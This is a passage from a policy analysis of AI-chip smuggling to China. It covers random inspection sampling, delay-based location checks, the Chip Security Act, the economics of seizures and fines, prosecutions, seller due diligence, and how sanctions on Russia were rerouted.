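Inspectors also need to look beyond the places that owners declare. In the 1980s, the International Atomic Energy Agency focused on inspecting individual facilities in Iraq, which is partly why it missed the country's secret nuclear weapons programme. It later began to use a much wider range of information about each country. For AI chips, that could mean comparing inspection results with trade records, electricity use and listings on the Chinese grey market.

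### How many chips would inspectors need to check?

Far fewer than one might expect, if the choice is truly random. Suppose smugglers have diverted a share *f* of all exported chips, and inspectors pick *n* chips. The chance that any one pick is still in its proper place is 1 − *f*. The chance that all of them are is (1 − *f*)^*n*, so the chance of finding at least one diverted chip is:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

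If smugglers have diverted 0.1% of chips and inspectors check 5,000, the inspectors have about a 99.3% chance (1 − 0.999^5,000) of finding at least one diverted chip.

| Share of chips diverted | 50 checks | 500 checks | 5,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 39% | 99.3% |
| 1% | 39% | 99.3% | Nearly 100% |
| 10% | 99.5% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

The total number of chips hardly affects how well checking a sample works, as long as the total is much larger than the sample. Checking 5,000 chips works about as well for a fleet of ten million as for a fleet of one million.

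Finding a diverted chip would help mainly by giving investigators a buyer to examine, who may have diverted many more. The discovery alone would not stop much smuggling. If 0.1% of a fleet of a million chips were diverted, 1,000 would be missing, and inspectors would find about five of them on average.

Random checks would also measure the share of chips that had gone missing, rather than estimate it as studies of smuggling do now. If the share were 3%, about 150 of 5,000 checks would find a chip missing, which would put the true share at roughly 2.5% to 3.5%. By contrast, the top of Epoch AI's range for smuggled computing power is more than five times the bottom.

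The calculation makes three large assumptions:

- BIS has a complete register of chips and their current owners. Inspectors can't pick a chip that is missing from the register, and a register that lists only the first buyer soon goes out of date.
- Inspectors get access to every chip they choose. If owners can refuse without consequences, those with something to hide will do so.
- Nobody substitutes another chip or a replica for the one requested.

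If substitution fooled inspectors four times out of five, the chance of finding a diverted chip in 5,000 checks would fall from 99.3% to 63%. Inspectors would need 25,000 checks to restore the 99.3% chance, and if substitution always worked, no number of checks would be enough.

The chips to be checked also have to be chosen independently of one another. Chips tend to go missing in large batches, so checking 5,000 chips in one compliant data centre reveals almost nothing about chips elsewhere. BIS's existing end-use checks can't replace this kind of sample, because analysts select them based on risk. That is sensible for finding violations, but the results can't show how common diversion is.

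### Timing a chip's reply

Delay-based location checks work because no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip that replied, which a sticker on a case can't do. The time the reply takes sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server.

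Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so each millisecond of delay allows for at most 150 kilometres of distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose the trusted server is in Singapore and the chip should be in Johor, just across the border in Malaysia. If the reply takes four milliseconds, the chip is no more than 600 kilometres from the server, so it can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away. A reply from Shenzhen would take at least 17 milliseconds even at the speed of light, and realistically at least about 26, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed.

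A fast reply can show that a chip is near the server, but a slow reply doesn't show that it is in China. A chip that takes 40 milliseconds to reply could be in Shenzhen, or in Johor on a slow network. If a chip always replies slowly while its neighbours reply quickly, that would be a good reason for a visit.

The method is less precise than satellite positioning, but the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) preferred it in an early study, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, because satellite signals are easier to fake. The loss of precision matters little in Singapore but more near China. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border, so regulators would need a trusted server close to the chip and a very fast reply to be sure which side of the border the chip was on.

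A chip in a crate has no power or network connection, so it can't reply to a location check. The method therefore can't locate chips on the way from the factory to the data centre, which is when smugglers allegedly diverted the goods in Operation Gatekeeper and the Keelung case. At best, a regulator would notice later that a chip had never reported. With a register of chips and a deadline for their first report, that would be a useful lead, but the servers might have been in China for months by then.

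American authorities can also cover part of this gap with physical tracking devices, which they have secretly put in some chip shipments, according to *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*, an August 2025 Reuters report carried by Harapan Daily. Two people with direct knowledge said the authorities tracked only selected shipments under investigation. The trackers can show where those shipments go, but not where shipments that investigators have no reason to suspect end up.

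### Nvidia's software

Developers have built a basic version of the delay check for the H100, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is working on its own. Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia's version measures how long communication with Nvidia-run servers takes and will appear first on Blackwell chips. It is part of opt-in software that helps data-centre operators manage their hardware.

An honest operator could use the software to show that its chips are in place, but a smuggler would not turn it on. While the software remains voluntary, a chip that doesn't report is not suspicious, because many law-abiding customers won't use it either.

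Nvidia would also have a conflict of interest, because it would be checking on its own customers, and it was slow to account for Megaspeed's chips. To avoid this, CSET recommends that an independent organisation certified by BIS run the servers. CSET also wants one body to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. Otherwise each owner would report on its own chips, and a dishonest owner could stop reporting.

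### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025, would require some form of verification. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on March 26, 2026, a week after the Supermicro indictment gave it new urgency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

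By July, Senate negotiators planned to add the bill to the annual defence bill (Senator Banks's office, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). Tim Scott, the last senator whose approval was needed, agreed on December 3, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The House text of the defence bill, released on December 8, includes the Chip Security Act (AIAIAI.FYI, *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts*, 2026). A House vote was possible that week (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). The measure was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

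The version of the Chip Security Act that the House committee approved would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible, as far as practicable, to verify reliably whether a chip has gone somewhere it shouldn't (main provisions quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

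The committee's version of the bill does not require every chip to report its location, although news reports often describe the bill as a tracking mandate. The department could choose delay-based checks, regular inspections or another method. It could also accept a company's own certification that it still has all its chips. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) allowed that last option only for American-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries, and only if they kept continuous, secure control of the chips.

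That flexibility would let the department start with methods that already exist. CSET similarly recommends that companies test different methods before BIS decides whether to require a particular one. But the law could change little if the department settled for paperwork and announced visits. Rehman, who has no legal background, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, which need not be random or at short notice. Commerce could fix this by requiring surprise visits in its own rules.

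### Objections and replies

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia never put this in writing and did not respond to a request to confirm it. Given the H100 prototype, it is hard to call the basic method infeasible, but it is fair to call a system covering millions of chips in many countries untested.

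Security is a more serious concern. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that mandatory location features would give attackers new ways into systems that run on the chips, including those of US allies. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that delay-based checks protect privacy and do not allow government surveillance. In Avellar and Grunewald's design, the chip needs only a narrow function that signs a short message using identification features advanced chips already have, which is much less dangerous than a remote off switch. But any new firmware can contain mistakes, so independent experts should test it before a government requires it.

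Even a secure system might put off customers. Chinese commentators already suspect American chips of containing backdoors, and buyers elsewhere may not want hardware that reports to a server under American control. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund expects such a system to increase sales, because officials who could check where chips were would be willing to approve more exports. Both effects are plausible, and which is larger will depend partly on who runs the servers and what they record.

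The direct cost seems manageable. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the trusted servers. The upper figure would buy about 31 B300 servers at American prices. It does not cover a register of owners or investigators to follow up suspicious results, which may be why CSET describes the overall cost as feasible but "non-trivial". In a CSET comparison, delay-based checks were more cost-effective than physical inspections. An officer has to travel to each site, while a server can check many thousands of chips remotely.

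Determined opponents will try to evade the system, and might interfere with the timing of replies or compromise a trusted server. Avellar and Grunewald suggest partial defences, including more trusted servers near high-risk places and a register of each chip's approved location. CSET thinks the public debate has paid too little attention to such weaknesses, but it still expects location checks to help by generating leads and making smuggling more expensive. That is a realistic standard, since a small trader with a few dozen servers is less able to defeat the checks than a state-backed company.

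Location also doesn't show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be serving an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. This is a strong objection to enforcing the November 2026 rule on foreign data centres that supply Chinese companies with location checks alone. To enforce that rule, auditors would need to examine how much computing power each customer had used, and Avellar and Grunewald rate such audits only "medium". The objection is weaker for smuggling, where the violation is that the chip is in China.

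Chips that are already in China would be the hardest to bring into the system. The bill's requirement covers chips exported or transferred after it takes effect. Older models would need new firmware to work with the system, and the Chinese owner of a smuggled H100 has no reason to install it.

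## Do seizures and prosecutions make smuggling unprofitable?

A smuggler could lose four out of five servers to customs and still break even at the prices sellers were asking in China in December 2026. The seizures that Malaysia and Taiwan announced that year amounted to less than 1% of the estimated flow. Prosecution is a more serious threat than losing the goods, but mainly to people within reach of American police, and charges often come years after the chips were smuggled.

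### The break-even point

Suppose a smuggler buys chips for *C*, can resell them in China for *R*, and risks nothing except the goods. If the authorities intercept a share *p* of shipments, the average profit is (1 − *p*)*R* − *C*. It falls to zero when:

*p* = 1 − *C*/*R*

Epoch AI lists two deals with both the cost of the chips and their resale price. In one, 4,800 chips cost $180 million and a broker sold them for $230 million, so smuggling them would break even if the chance of interception were 1 − 180/230, or about 22%. In the other, about 2,000 chips cost $50 million and sold for $103 million, which gives a break-even chance of 51%. Both deals come from press reports, and brokers may exaggerate, but they show that smugglers can tolerate more seizures when the markup is higher. Journalists found in 2024 that smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones. A modest seizure rate could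 have wiped out the profit at such prices, since the break-even chance is only 9% at a 10% markup.

These are averages over many shipments. A single seizure can ruin a small trader who has put all their money into one pallet, so such a trader needs better odds than the formula gives.

Seizures also push up the price. If customs stops a share *p* of shipments, sellers have to charge 1/(1 − *p*) times as much to cover their losses. Stopping 1% of shipments adds about 1% to the price, and stopping 30% adds 43%. Chinese buyers were paying about 50% more than the American price in mid-2025, and sellers were asking several times that price by late 2026. Seizures therefore work like a tax on smuggling, and end the trade only if they raise the price beyond what buyers will pay.

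### Freight, fines and prison

A smuggler also has to pay for freight, storage, shell companies and commissions. If these cost *K*, and an interception also brings a fine of *F*, the break-even chance becomes:

*p* = (*R* − *C* − *K*) / (*R* + *F*)

The table sets *K* at 10% of the purchase price, which is a guess (air freight alone is under 1%), and *F* at twice the purchase price. Under the Export Control Reform Act, the maximum civil penalty BIS can impose for a large shipment is twice its value. BIS applied that ratio in February 2026, when it announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials for illegally shipping $126 million of chipmaking equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary, according to Gerut.

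| Deal | Cost | Resale value | Break-even if the smuggler loses only the goods | With 10% extra costs | With extra costs and the fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 chips | $180 million | $230 million | 22% | 14% | 5% |
| About 2,000 chips | $50 million | $103 million | 51% | 47% | 24% |
| One B300 server, December 2026 | $550,000 | $3 million | 82% | 80% | 58% |

The fine makes a big difference to a deal with a thin margin. But the government has to collect it, which is hard if the smuggler used a shell company like Hao Global.

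Investigators can also impose a fine when they discover a shipment too late to stop it. Suppose they eventually find a quarter of all schemes, as Epoch AI assumes, and collect twice the purchase price each time. The fine would then average half the purchase price across all schemes, including those never found. For the first deal in the table, that is $90 million, far more than its $32 million profit after costs. The second deal would still be profitable, with an average fine of $25 million against a profit of $48 million.

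Actual collections fall well short of that. In the year to May 2026, BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over illegal transfers of semiconductor technology to China, according to Gerut. About $347 million came from Applied Materials and Cadence, a chip-design software company, in cases that were not about smuggling AI chips.

Prison is harder to put into the formula. Conspiring to violate export controls carries a maximum sentence of 20 years, according to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*, but judges rarely impose it. For a first offender who evades national-security export controls, federal sentencing guidelines start at a little over five years, and a guilty plea usually reduces that. Someone with a 10% chance of serving five years faces six months in prison on average. Most people would refuse that risk even for $2.5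 million, a 5% commission on $50 million of chips, but a smuggling network needs only a few people who accept.

### Who pays and who profits

Hao Global bought nearly all of its chips with money from China, so its Chinese customers probably bore most of the loss when BIS stopped a shipment. The person facing prison is Alan Hao Hsu, who owned the company and dealt with the seller. The customers had more to gain from the chips, but they were outside the reach of American courts and may have broken no Chinese law.

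The Supermicro case has a similar pattern. Yih-Shyan Liaw, the American co-founder, is awaiting trial. Ruei-Tsang Chang, a Taiwanese former sales manager, remains at large, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). On December 8, 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges against a fourth man, Shuwei Shao, a Chinese citizen whom it describes as a fugitive. Shao allegedly used his companies to hide that he was ordering servers for Megaspeed and customers in China. The department says one of those companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems.

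US officials also suspect that the technology group Alibaba was one of several end customers for the Supermicro servers, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026). Neither Alibaba nor Supermicro, which sold the servers, is a defendant. Supermicro says the case has not affected its business operations.

Seizing the goods is the only penalty available to US authorities that reliably costs a Chinese buyer money. If they arrest the owner of a pass-through company, the buyer can replace that person.

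### What the American cases have produced

An indictment or a criminal complaint is only an accusation. A guilty plea is an admission that leads to a conviction once a judge accepts it. A defendant who goes to trial is convicted only if the prosecution proves its case beyond reasonable doubt.

By December 2026, Hsu, his company and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor in the Supermicro case, had pleaded guilty. No trial verdict or prison sentence seems to be public in the cases below. The last column measures time from the first alleged shipment, or from the first order if nothing shipped.

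| Case | Value or quantity | Main charges | Stage in December 2026 | Sentence | Time to public charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions | About 1,600 H100s | Export control violations | Charged August 2025 | None known | 34 months |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | 400 A100s, plus failed attempts | Export control conspiracy | Charged November 2025 | None known | 13 months |
| Hao Global and Hsu | $160.8 million, including attempts | Smuggling, unlawful export | Guilty pleas | None public | 13 months |
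| Gong and Yuan | $30.3 million of goods seized | Conspiracy to smuggle (Gong) and to violate export controls (Yuan) | Pleaded not guilty | None | 9 months |
| Supermicro: Sun | $2.5 billion in the whole case | Conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle, defraud the US and obstruct justice | Guilty plea, October 2026 | None public | 29 months |
| Supermicro: Liaw | As above | Conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle and defraud the US | Pleaded not guilty, awaiting trial | None | 29 months |
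| Supermicro: Chang and Shao | As above | Export control conspiracy, with further counts against Chang | At large | None | 29 months (Chang), 38 months (Shao) |
| Kelly, Zheng and English | $170 million order, which failed | Conspiracy to smuggle and violate export controls | Charged March 2026 | None known | 29 months |
| Greg Lui | More than $300 million | Export control conspiracy, smuggling, money-laundering conspiracy | Indicted September 2026 | None | 33 to 45 months |

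The three quickest cases all involved goods that the authorities stopped before they reached China. A seizure can give investigators boxes, labels and a warehouse address while the suspects are still operating. Without a seizure, investigators may have to reconstruct old sales from records. David Rybicki, a lawyer who defends companies in such cases, told Gerut that most investigations take years. At the pace of the Supermicro case, someone who began smuggling B300s in December 2026 would not face charges until spring 2029.

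Sun's guilty plea makes the account of the fake servers more credible, because that account previously came only from prosecutors. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that the indictment described Sun as a "fixer" who helped stage the replicas in December 2025 and lied to a Commerce Department officer during the inspection. The plea does not establish what Liaw did.

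Some investigations may never have reached prosecutors. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* reports that insiders allege Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his deputies impeded inquiries into the smuggling. One source said that cases "died inside Commerce" and that the department's investigators turned to the FBI. CBS did not name the insiders in its summary, and nobody has tested their claims in court. If the claims are true, some detected smuggling did not lead to a case, so a smuggler's chance of being punished is lower than the chance of being detected.

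### The Greg Lui case

Prosecutors allege that servers from Lui's company, EarthMade Computer in suburban Los Angeles, reached China through Malaysia and Singapore. An FBI official went further, alleging in the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) that Lui had sold the technology to the Chinese government.

*Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) describes one alleged deal in which Lui ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million and arranged their shipment from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. Each server cost about $281,000, close to the price of an eight-chip H100 server. A co-conspirator later told a Malaysian official that the servers had gone to a buyer in China.

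The payments were also odd. According to the indictment, EarthMade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. Exporters normally pay shipping companies, so a bank should have questioned such large payments in the other direction, but they would not have appeared on a customs declaration.

Lui could receive up to 20 years in prison for each of the two conspiracy charges and 10 years for smuggling. Even if prosecutors prove everything, the first servers will by then have been in China for about three years or more.

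### Would longer sentences help?

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker modelled offenders as people who compare the gain from a crime with the likely penalty. In the simplest version of the model, a 1% chance of a $100 million fine deters as much as a 10% chance of a $10 million fine. Raising fines therefore looks attractive, because it costs much less than hiring investigators.

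Daniel Nagin's 2013 review of research on ordinary crime, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, found much more consistent evidence that a higher chance of punishment deters crime than that harsher punishment does. The deterrent effect of certainty came mainly from the risk of arrest. Adding years to already long sentences seemed to deter few extra crimes.

Small but reliable punishments have worked in some places but not others. In a randomised trial in Hawaii, probationers went to jail for a few days almost every time they broke the rules. Hawken and Kleiman (2009) found in *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions* that, after a year, these probationers were 55% less likely to have been arrested again than people on ordinary probation. A later trial at four sites on the US mainland found no overall reduction in new arrests.

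Tax evasion is a closer comparison. Kleven and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers, some of whom the authorities audited at random. People evaded almost no tax on income that employers or banks had also reported to the government, but evasion was substantial when the government relied on the taxpayer's own report. Letters warning of an audit also made people report more income. For chips, the equivalent of an employer's report would be someone other than the smuggler reporting each resale.

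There seems to be no comparable study of export controls. Chip brokers compare costs and profits for a living, so they may respond to severe penalties more than drug offenders do. A trader with a legitimate business and a house in California has a lot to lose. But a longer maximum sentence does little to deter a fugitive, and a company with no assets can't pay a larger fine. Extra money for investigators would probably deter most smugglers more than heavier penalties would.

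### What a supplier has to know

A company that exports restricted chips without a licence can face a civil penalty even if it made an honest mistake, but its suppliers are usually liable only if they had "knowledge" of the violation.

The Export Administration Regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregarded facts it knew or deliberately avoided learning others. To convict someone of a crime, prosecutors must also prove wilfulness, which broadly means that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful.

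Suppose a distributor in Texas sells 40 servers to a local company that says it will run them in Dallas. If the company has a working data centre and later sends the servers to Shenzhen in secret, the distributor is probably not liable. But if the company has no data centre, pays from a Hong Kong account and wants the servers packed for air freight, the distributor has good reason to expect an export and has to resolve its doubts before it sells. A manager who tells the sales staff not to ask questions makes the distributor's legal position worse.

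Under BIS guidance, "self-blinding" does not protect a company from liability and would count against it in an enforcement case. Senators on the Banking Committee quoted this warning in a letter to the Commerce Department about Nvidia and Supermicro. They argued that if Nvidia could not detect diversion through Southeast Asia, it was "extremely implausible" that it could meet the end-user requirements for direct sales to China.

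BIS has also published lists of warning signs, including some for data centres, according to Morrison Foerster. A seller that ignores a listed sign will find it harder to plead ignorance. But the lists do not oblige a chipmaker to visit every customer or find out where its chips went. New guidance in the summer of 2026 did not add such duties for chip producers either, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. According to The Star's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026), Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, complained that the guidance also left a gap at an earlier stage, because TSMC and other chip manufacturers no longer had to make extra checks.

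The knowledge test therefore gives sellers a reason not to investigate their customers, because they may find something that obliges them to refuse a profitable order. Sellers that ask only routine questions can often remain ignorant without deliberately avoiding the truth, and deliberate avoidance is difficult to prove.

So far, prosecutors have mostly charged individuals. Supermicro is not a defendant in either of the March 2026 US cases involving its servers, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. PBS NewsHour's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) reported that Taiwan charged one Nvidia employee and two from Supermicro in the Keelung case.

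### Nvidia's customer checks

In June 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned the accuracy of Nvidia's public statements about chip diversion and asked the company's general counsel and the head of its audit committee about compliance with export controls, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Probes NVIDIA's Compliance With Export Control Laws and Regulations* (2026). By October, US officials were reportedly citing gaps in Nvidia's due diligence.

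On November 17, a group of 15 national-security and AI policy specialists, including McGuire and a former CIA inspector general, asked the Justice Department to investigate whether Nvidia kept selling to customers or middlemen after it had evidence of diversion, or "deliberately blinded itself to export control violations" (*DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling*, 2026). This wording closely follows the legal test. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy advocacy group, organised their letter.

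On the same day, Nvidia's board announced a committee to oversee national security and export control compliance. A person familiar with the matter told NBC News that Nvidia was not the target of any existing national-security investigation. The Justice Department would not discuss whether it was investigating.

Megaspeed is an obvious case for the new committee to examine. The Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. A month later, Nvidia put Megaspeed, its largest customer in Southeast Asia, on its no-sell list. That was quick, but it is unclear what Nvidia had noticed about Megaspeed before officials asked.

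Another case suggests that Nvidia's staff were checking for the wrong thing when they visited customers. Epoch AI cites a press account of a broker who placed a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company. The order was so large that Nvidia required an on-site inspection to make sure the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI still includes the deal's 2,400 chips in its list of diverted hardware.

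Nvidia told Gerut that its partners must commit to strict compliance and that its own due diligence had led to prosecutions. It repeated that it does not support diverted systems and called diversion "a recipe for failure". But buyers who pay several times the American price evidently expect the servers to work.

A better argument for Nvidia is that it has since tightened its checks. It sent inspectors to customers in Asia, telephoned others and cut its list of authorised buyers there by more than half, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia*. The companies it dropped were not necessarily smugglers, but if so many could not pass the new checks, the earlier ones were probably too weak. According to the headline, Nvidia acted under pressure from Washington, which suggests that it could have done more sooner.

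Buyers inside the United States are a separate problem. At least two California companies that buy Nvidia's most advanced chips have Chinese owners, according to CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips*. Their ownership does not show that either broke the law, since export controls generally do not stop a Chinese-owned company from buying chips in California and using them there.

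The public evidence supports the criticism that Nvidia checked its customers poorly, but it does not show that the company knowingly supplied smugglers. Caro (2026), in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, frames the criticism in terms of incentives, describing a company that "grew rich without knowing where its chips went".

### Making sellers share the cost

A penalty affects sellers more than it does a shell company, because sellers have money, American offices and a reputation to protect. In CyberScoop's *We're only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg*, Jack Burnham, a China analyst at FDD, argues for moving enforcement "from the airport gate to the factory floor". He proposes laws that would require closer scrutiny of buyers before goods reach customs.

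If visiting a customer's data centre costs $20,000, it adds about 0.1% to the cost of a $16 million order for 40 servers, but more than 1% for an order of four. A law would therefore probably require visits only for orders above a minimum size. Smugglers could split their orders to stay below it unless distributors had to share their sales records.

A stricter law could also make sellers refuse honest customers. If a mistake could cost twice the value of the order, sellers would be safest dropping small Asian buyers altogether. A fairer rule would protect a seller that made specified checks and penalise one that skipped them, even if nobody could prove what it knew.

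**Rewards for informants** would encourage warehouse workers, forwarders and accountants to report things that never appear on a customs form. People in the trade gave investigators an important lead in Operation Gatekeeper, and an anonymous tip started Singapore's fraud investigation, apparently without any reward. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would pay informants a share of the fines that result from their information.

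Some evidence from corporate fraud suggests that rewards encourage people to report wrongdoing. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds it studied in American healthcare, where informants can often claim part of what the government recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. Healthcare differs in other ways too, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

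If rewards came only from fines, an informant entitled to 20% would get about $50 million from a $252 million penalty against a company like Applied Materials, but close to nothing from a shell company whose fine is never collected. BIS would need a fund that could also pay for information leading to a seizure. Even $100,000 might persuade a worker paid by the day to report being told to stick false labels on $11 million of hardware.

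Accredited auditors might go easy on the exporters who pay them. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a solution to the same problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their emissions.

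BIS could copy this design by charging exporters a fee, choosing the auditor itself and sending its own officers to repeat some of the visits. Repeat visits would be essential for chips because passing off replicas as servers for an afternoon is easier than hiding a factory's smoke for a year.

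## Does closing one route reduce the total or move it elsewhere?

A smuggler who loses a route can give up, pay more to keep going, or find another way to deliver, which researchers call displacement. The best-measured recent example is Russia, where Western export bans since 2022 reduced imports of the banned goods overall, although about half of the lost trade came back through other countries. Nobody has comparable figures for AI chips. Chinese companies can also leave the chips abroad and use them over the internet, an option a Russian missile factory lacks.

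### How to recognise displacement

Suppose Malaysia closes a route that carries 10,000 chips a month to China, and smugglers move 6,000 of them through Vietnam instead. The displacement rate is 60%, and the supply to China falls by 4,000:

net reduction = chips blocked × (1 − displacement rate)

The trade can also move to another product or legal arrangement. A company that can't get a B300 might buy older A100s or rent B300s in a foreign data centre. The table shows what each response would look like if Chinese demand stayed the same.

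| Response to a closed route | Chips on that route | Chips on other routes | Computing power available to Chinese companies | Chip price in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smugglers stop | Fall | No change | Falls by the full amount | Rises |
| Smugglers continue at higher cost | Fall | Rise by less | Falls by part of it | Rises |
| Smugglers easily switch country | Fall | Rise by as much | No change | Little change |
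| Buyers rent chips abroad | Fall | No change | Little change | Little change |

To tell whether closing a route reduced smuggling or moved it elsewhere, a researcher would need monthly counts for that route and its likely replacements, the prices buyers paid, and the amount of computing power buyers rented. They would also need a comparison group that the crackdown didn't affect, because demand for AI chips changes for many other reasons. For smuggled chips, only the prices are public, and most are asking prices.

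### What happened to Russia's imports

Russia's customs service recorded which country shipped each consignment and which country made the goods. In *Trade Sanctions*, Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025) matched those records up to December 2023 with a list of about 72,000 banned combinations of product and exporting country. The bans covered 36% of Russia's pre-war imports by value.

The method, difference-in-differences, compares how banned and permitted trade changed after the invasion. For example, if Germany banned a type of pump and another country did not, the method could compare changes in the two countries' exports of that pump to Russia. The analysis also adjusts for changes in Russia's demand for each product and for the general collapse of its trade with some countries.

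Russia's imports of banned goods from the countries that imposed the bans fell by 62% relative to other trade. Its imports of the same products from friendlier countries, including China, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, Hong Kong, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, rose by about 150%. Nearly all of that increase came from goods made outside these friendlier countries, mostly in the countries that imposed the bans. The increase took about four months to become clear, perhaps because buyers needed time to find new suppliers.

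Russia's imports from friendlier countries rose by 150%, but this did not make up for the 62% fall in imports from countries that banned the sales, because the friendlier countries had sold Russia much less before the bans. If Russia had bought $80 million of a product from countries that later banned it and $20 million from friendlier ones, imports from the first group would fall to about $30 million and imports from the second would rise to $50 million, leaving the total down by a fifth. Egorov and colleagues estimate that total imports of the affected products fell by 27% on average.

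Russian companies that had relied on those imports also lost 14% of their revenue relative to similar companies, and those in science and technology lost about 20%. That makes it unlikely that the missing goods were simply entering without paperwork.

The bans reduced imports by 27% on average, but they did not reduce imports of critical components used directly in weapons. Russia apparently made sure to get what it most wanted, which is a discouraging precedent for controls on AI chips.

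Other data are more favourable. In *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026) followed 50 types of goods that Western governments consider most important to Russia's war, including chips, navigation equipment and bearings. They found that the value of these imports fell by more than half for an extended period. But they had to rely mainly on what other countries reported selling to Russia, and they warn that this undercounts the trade. Exporters who fear sanctions have a reason to hide their sales, so some of the apparent fall may be unreported trade.

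*EU's Export Embargoes on Russia* (Ito, 2026) found that increased sales by countries friendlier to Russia offset about half of the $20 billion drop in the EU's exports of sanctioned goods to Russia in 2022, and almost all of the drop in 2023. These figures seem to be year-on-year changes. If so, the increase in 2023 replaced only that year's further losses, and most of the gap left from 2022 remained.

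Ito also found only limited evidence of goods travelling from the EU through a third country to Russia, whereas Egorov and colleagues found a lot of rerouting. The Russian records are better evidence on this point because they list the country of origin. Ito had to infer the origin from whether a country both bought more of a product from the EU and sold more of it to Russia.

### When pressure reached one country

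India is the clearest example of a route opening and closing. In a typical month of 2023, Russia bought between $1 million and $10 million of electronic components, navigation equipment and cameras there. In August 2024 it bought $137 million. According to Risinger and colleagues, a senior US Treasury official had reportedly written to India's banking association that July with a thinly veiled threat against banks that handled such deals. In September the trade fell by 95%, to $7 million.

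Banks have far more to lose than a trading company, so they may stop a whole category of payments to protect themselves. But we can't tell from this case how much Russia lost overall, because Risinger and colleagues do not identify where its buyers went next. Malaysia's sales to Russia of a different group of goods, mainly mechanical parts such as bearings, followed a similar pattern. They peaked at $20 million in August 2024 and were below $1 million in most months of 2025.

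The evidence is weaker for other well-known hubs:

- **Hong Kong** became Russia's largest source of the most sensitive chips, but its monthly sales hardly replaced what Dutch suppliers alone had sold before the war. Its share of the wider trade did not grow much.
- **The United Arab Emirates** supplied about 5% of Russia's war-critical imports in 2023, according to an earlier investigation that Risinger and colleagues cite. It publishes no product-level trade figures, so later changes are unknown.
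- **Central Asia** is only partly visible, since Kazakhstan's figures stop in February 2024. Ito estimates that the EU's sanctions raised exports of the affected goods to Russia from Kazakhstan, Azerbaijan and Iran by 63%.

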